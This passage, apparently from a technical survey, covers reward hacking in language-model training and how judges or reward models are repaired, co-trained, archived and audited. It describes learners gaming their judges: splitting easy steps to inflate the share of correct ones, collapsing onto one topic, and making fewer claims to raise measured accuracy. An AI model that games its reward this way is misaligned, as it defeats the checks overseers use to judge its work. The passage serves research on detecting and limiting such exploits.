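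After two rounds of repair, the adversary's attacks no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although in a simulated test their best quality was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and a different attack might still succeed, as new attacks did against each repaired version of KataGo.

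### Training the judge and the learner together

Some newer methods update the judge continually instead of in separate rounds. In reinforced adversarial learning (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*), the judge learns to distinguish reference answers from a generator's answers. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference. The reference answers are the only source of truth, and no one labels the generator's answers as right or wrong.

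This can work well when the references are all correct and leave little room for style. On four-digit multiplication, a generator trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge got 94.9% of answers right, about the same as one rewarded by an exact checker (93.8%). With a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, it got 86.1%. On a harder task combining arithmetic and code, small judges stopped helping or made the generator worse.

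Bou and colleagues also trained a generator to write research abstracts, using biomedical abstracts as references. When a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the judge, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. A generator with a co-trained judge learned to write varied biomedical abstracts. The frozen judge was also a different model from the co-trained one and compared abstracts in pairs, so updating the judge may not explain the whole difference.

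Co-training can be unstable because the reward for a habit depends on how common the habit is. Suppose 20% of real abstracts mention a pilot study. If 80% of generated ones do, and the judge sees equal numbers of each, an abstract that mentions a pilot study has a 20 / (20 + 80) = 20% chance of being real. If the generator cuts its share to 5%, the chance rises to 20 / (20 + 5) = 80%, and the habit becomes rewarding again. If the judge adapts slowly, the generator can keep swinging between overusing the habit and underusing it.

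Bou and colleagues observed repeated rises and falls of this general kind, most clearly when they trained a generator to write abstracts for medical research grants. They used several methods to limit them:

- The judge skips updates when it already distinguishes the two sources too easily.
- The judge's training data include some of the generator's past output.
- A slowly changing copy of the judge supplies the reward. After each update, the copy moves only part of the way towards the judge's new weights.

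The judge's accuracy on new abstracts still fell and recovered repeatedly, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high, so it was adapting to new tricks without forgetting the earlier ones.

In the final test, biomedical experts mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of comparisons. But the generator received only a grant's title, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented. The method rewards abstracts for resembling the references, which they can do closely without being true.

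In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a generator wrote reasoning that might have led to a given answer, and a critic learned to distinguish it from a model's real reasoning. The first critic, which was smaller than the generator, learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. These worked well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing useful to learn. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator.

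Wang trained the generator and critic together for five rounds, stopping when scores from an outside language model levelled off. The outside model rated how likely the reasoning was to be genuine, not whether it was correct. It gave real reasoning an average of 0.66 and the generator's reasoning 0.68, which rose to 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four attempts. Generated reasoning can't be more genuine than real reasoning, so the critic and the outside model probably both favor some feature that real reasoning often lacks.

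### A critic that names one point to check

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the learned critic only has to name one likely error in an answer, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator then checks it. If the validator confirms the error, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The reward is constant-sum, as in debate, but the critic can't win by persuading a judge that a correct statement is false.

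For biographies, the validator was a fact-checking tool that used Wikipedia. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with RLAC, 88.9% of the statements in its eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every statement. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks, and the other method needed about 439,000. When the experimenters replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below its level before training.

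The experiments also support the view that a frozen critic works only for a while. On programming problems, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The frozen critic having fewer errors left to find can't easily explain the difference, because the generator paired with the trained critic wrote better programs.

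With biographies, the generator with a frozen critic produced an average of 17.8 correct statements, compared with 21.6 for the generator with a trained critic and 19.6 before training. Its share of correct statements was slightly higher than with a trained critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but it achieved this by making fewer statements. A trusted check that measures only the share of correct statements would not have detected this drop.

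### How judges cope with newer models

A judge can also become outdated without anyone exploiting it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two responses, using known answers to determine which was correct. They trained some judges on responses from weaker, mostly older models and others on responses from stronger, mostly newer ones.

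On maths problems, all nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models did better on the same answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so although the stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, that doesn't explain the whole drop. The new judges remained usable on the weaker models' answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below the old judges' to 2.1 points above it.

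Nearly every judge was also less accurate on questions it hadn't seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points. Developers should therefore test a repaired judge on new questions as well as new answers. None of the models in this study had trained against the judges, so a learner that had done so could cause larger errors.

### Learners move to the next flaw

Repairing one error leaves the others in place. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports opposite exploits under different reward rules. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps in a solution, learners split easy operations into many small steps. If one of four steps is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises it to 90%. Under another rule, learners put the whole solution into a single step, which earned full marks if the judge accepted it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that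 filters and a length-based reward stopped some exploits but introduced others.

One way to test a repair is to measure each known pattern's exposure again with the repaired judge. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern, the remaining exposures correctly predicted the next exploit in three of four runs, while the judge's false-positive rates alone predicted none. In their main runs, no pattern took hold if it started with fewer than 1.92 undeserved rewards per step, but in later runs patterns with 0.89 to 1.46 replaced an established exploit. With several learners, developers need to measure exposure for each one, because a pattern that is rare in one may be common in another.

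Developers can look for unlisted exploits by training a new dedicated exploiter against the repaired judge and comparing how long it takes to find one with how long this took before the repair.

### The judge forgets, or the two sides cycle

A judge retrained only on recent exploits may start accepting old ones again. The test is to keep an archive of exploits, labelled by a trusted check, and have every new judge score all of them. Suppose three successive judges accept these shares of the archived exploits:

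| | Exploits from round 1 | Exploits from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Judge 2, retrained on round 1 | 5% | 75% |
| Judge 3, retrained on round 2 only | 60% | 5% |

Judge 3 has forgotten most of what judge 2 learned, so learners can raise their reward by returning to their first exploit. If they do, and the next judge forgets the second exploit, training will cycle. The average reward would rise and fall the same way if learners found a new exploit each time, so developers need to check the archive to tell the two cases apart.

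The archive should also contain correct outputs, both old and new, because a judge that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of exploits.

Keeping old exploits in the training data helps prevent the judge from forgetting them, but their share of the data matters. Kirchner and colleagues gave all earlier provers equal weight, so with five sources, each would supply 20% of the data. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so the oldest of five sources would supply only 1/31, or about 3%.

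The evidence favours keeping the preference data from every earlier round when retraining the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models through four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy. A larger reward model supplied the preferences and served as the ground truth. Reward models trained on all the preferences collected so far gave much better results than those trained on only the latest preferences or on a fixed-size sample. Exploitation shrank over the rounds but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round.

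### All learners adapt to the judge's latest quirk

When several learners share a judge, each repair changes the reward for all of them at once. If the repaired judge has a new bias, they may all learn the same behavior within a few steps. Their agreement then looks like evidence that the behavior is good.

A control group can test for this. Suppose six of eight learners switch to the new judge while two continue with the old one. If all six begin opening their answers with a summary and the other two don't, the new judge is probably the cause. A trusted check can then show whether the summaries come with better answers. Scoring the answers with another judge is an easier first check. The exploits in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, for instance, worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in the training. As with Zhou's panels, though, a high score from a second judge doesn't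 prove the answers are better.

Repairing the judge can also make it score too low. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an automated search looked for programs that a learned judge would overrate. Against a frozen judge, it settled on programs with a true score of 0.178. When the experimenters corrected the judge with real outcomes in every round, the true score rose to 0.297, but the judge rated the programs 0.101 too low on average. With a sound checker, the true score reached 0.869, so correcting the judge closed only a small part of the gap.

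When several learners share a judge and most of the labelled exploits come from learner A, the judge may learn to reject A's style. It would then mark down A's correct answers and still accept the same exploit from B. Developers can test for this by comparing how often the judge accepts correct answers from each learner. They can reduce the risk by training the judge on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each learner.

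### Retraining the judge or stopping early

The alternative to repair is to leave the judge frozen and stop training before exploitation does much harm. This takes fewer resources, and the judge can't forget or cycle. Exploitation is also easier to measure, because the judge's scores mean the same thing throughout training.

Early stopping still needs access to ground truth, as Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments showed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies for 150 steps against deliberately flawed verifiers and scored every output with an exact verifier. Training went wrong in three ways, none of which was visible in the training score.

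A small audit can detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline. If a learner is right 70% of the time and an expert checks 200 of its answers at each of two checkpoints, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A fall of 15 points would stand out, but a fall of 2 points would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

Stopping early is better than repairing the judge when the learner becomes good enough before it starts exploiting the judge and developers can check enough answers to notice when exploitation starts. The results of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* support this for short projects, because repair extended stable training far more than it raised the best quality. The extra stability is worth more to developers who can't tell when quality peaks.

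Retraining the judge is better when exploitation begins before the learner has become useful, or when training will continue for a long time with models that keep improving. It also requires a steady supply of trustworthy labels. Without them, keeping a frozen judge with known errors is safer, because retraining could introduce errors that nobody has identified.

Learners that have already adopted an exploit may not recover after the judge is repaired. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was reliable, while methods that built on the previous policy often failed to recover from early exploitation. Restarting also discards real progress, so a compromise is to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared.

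With several learners, developers can combine the two approaches. If one learner in eight starts exploiting the judge, they can stop that learner, keep its weights and outputs away from the others, and let the rest continue with the frozen judge. If six of the eight have found the same exploit, the other two will probably find it too, so repairing the judge makes more sense.
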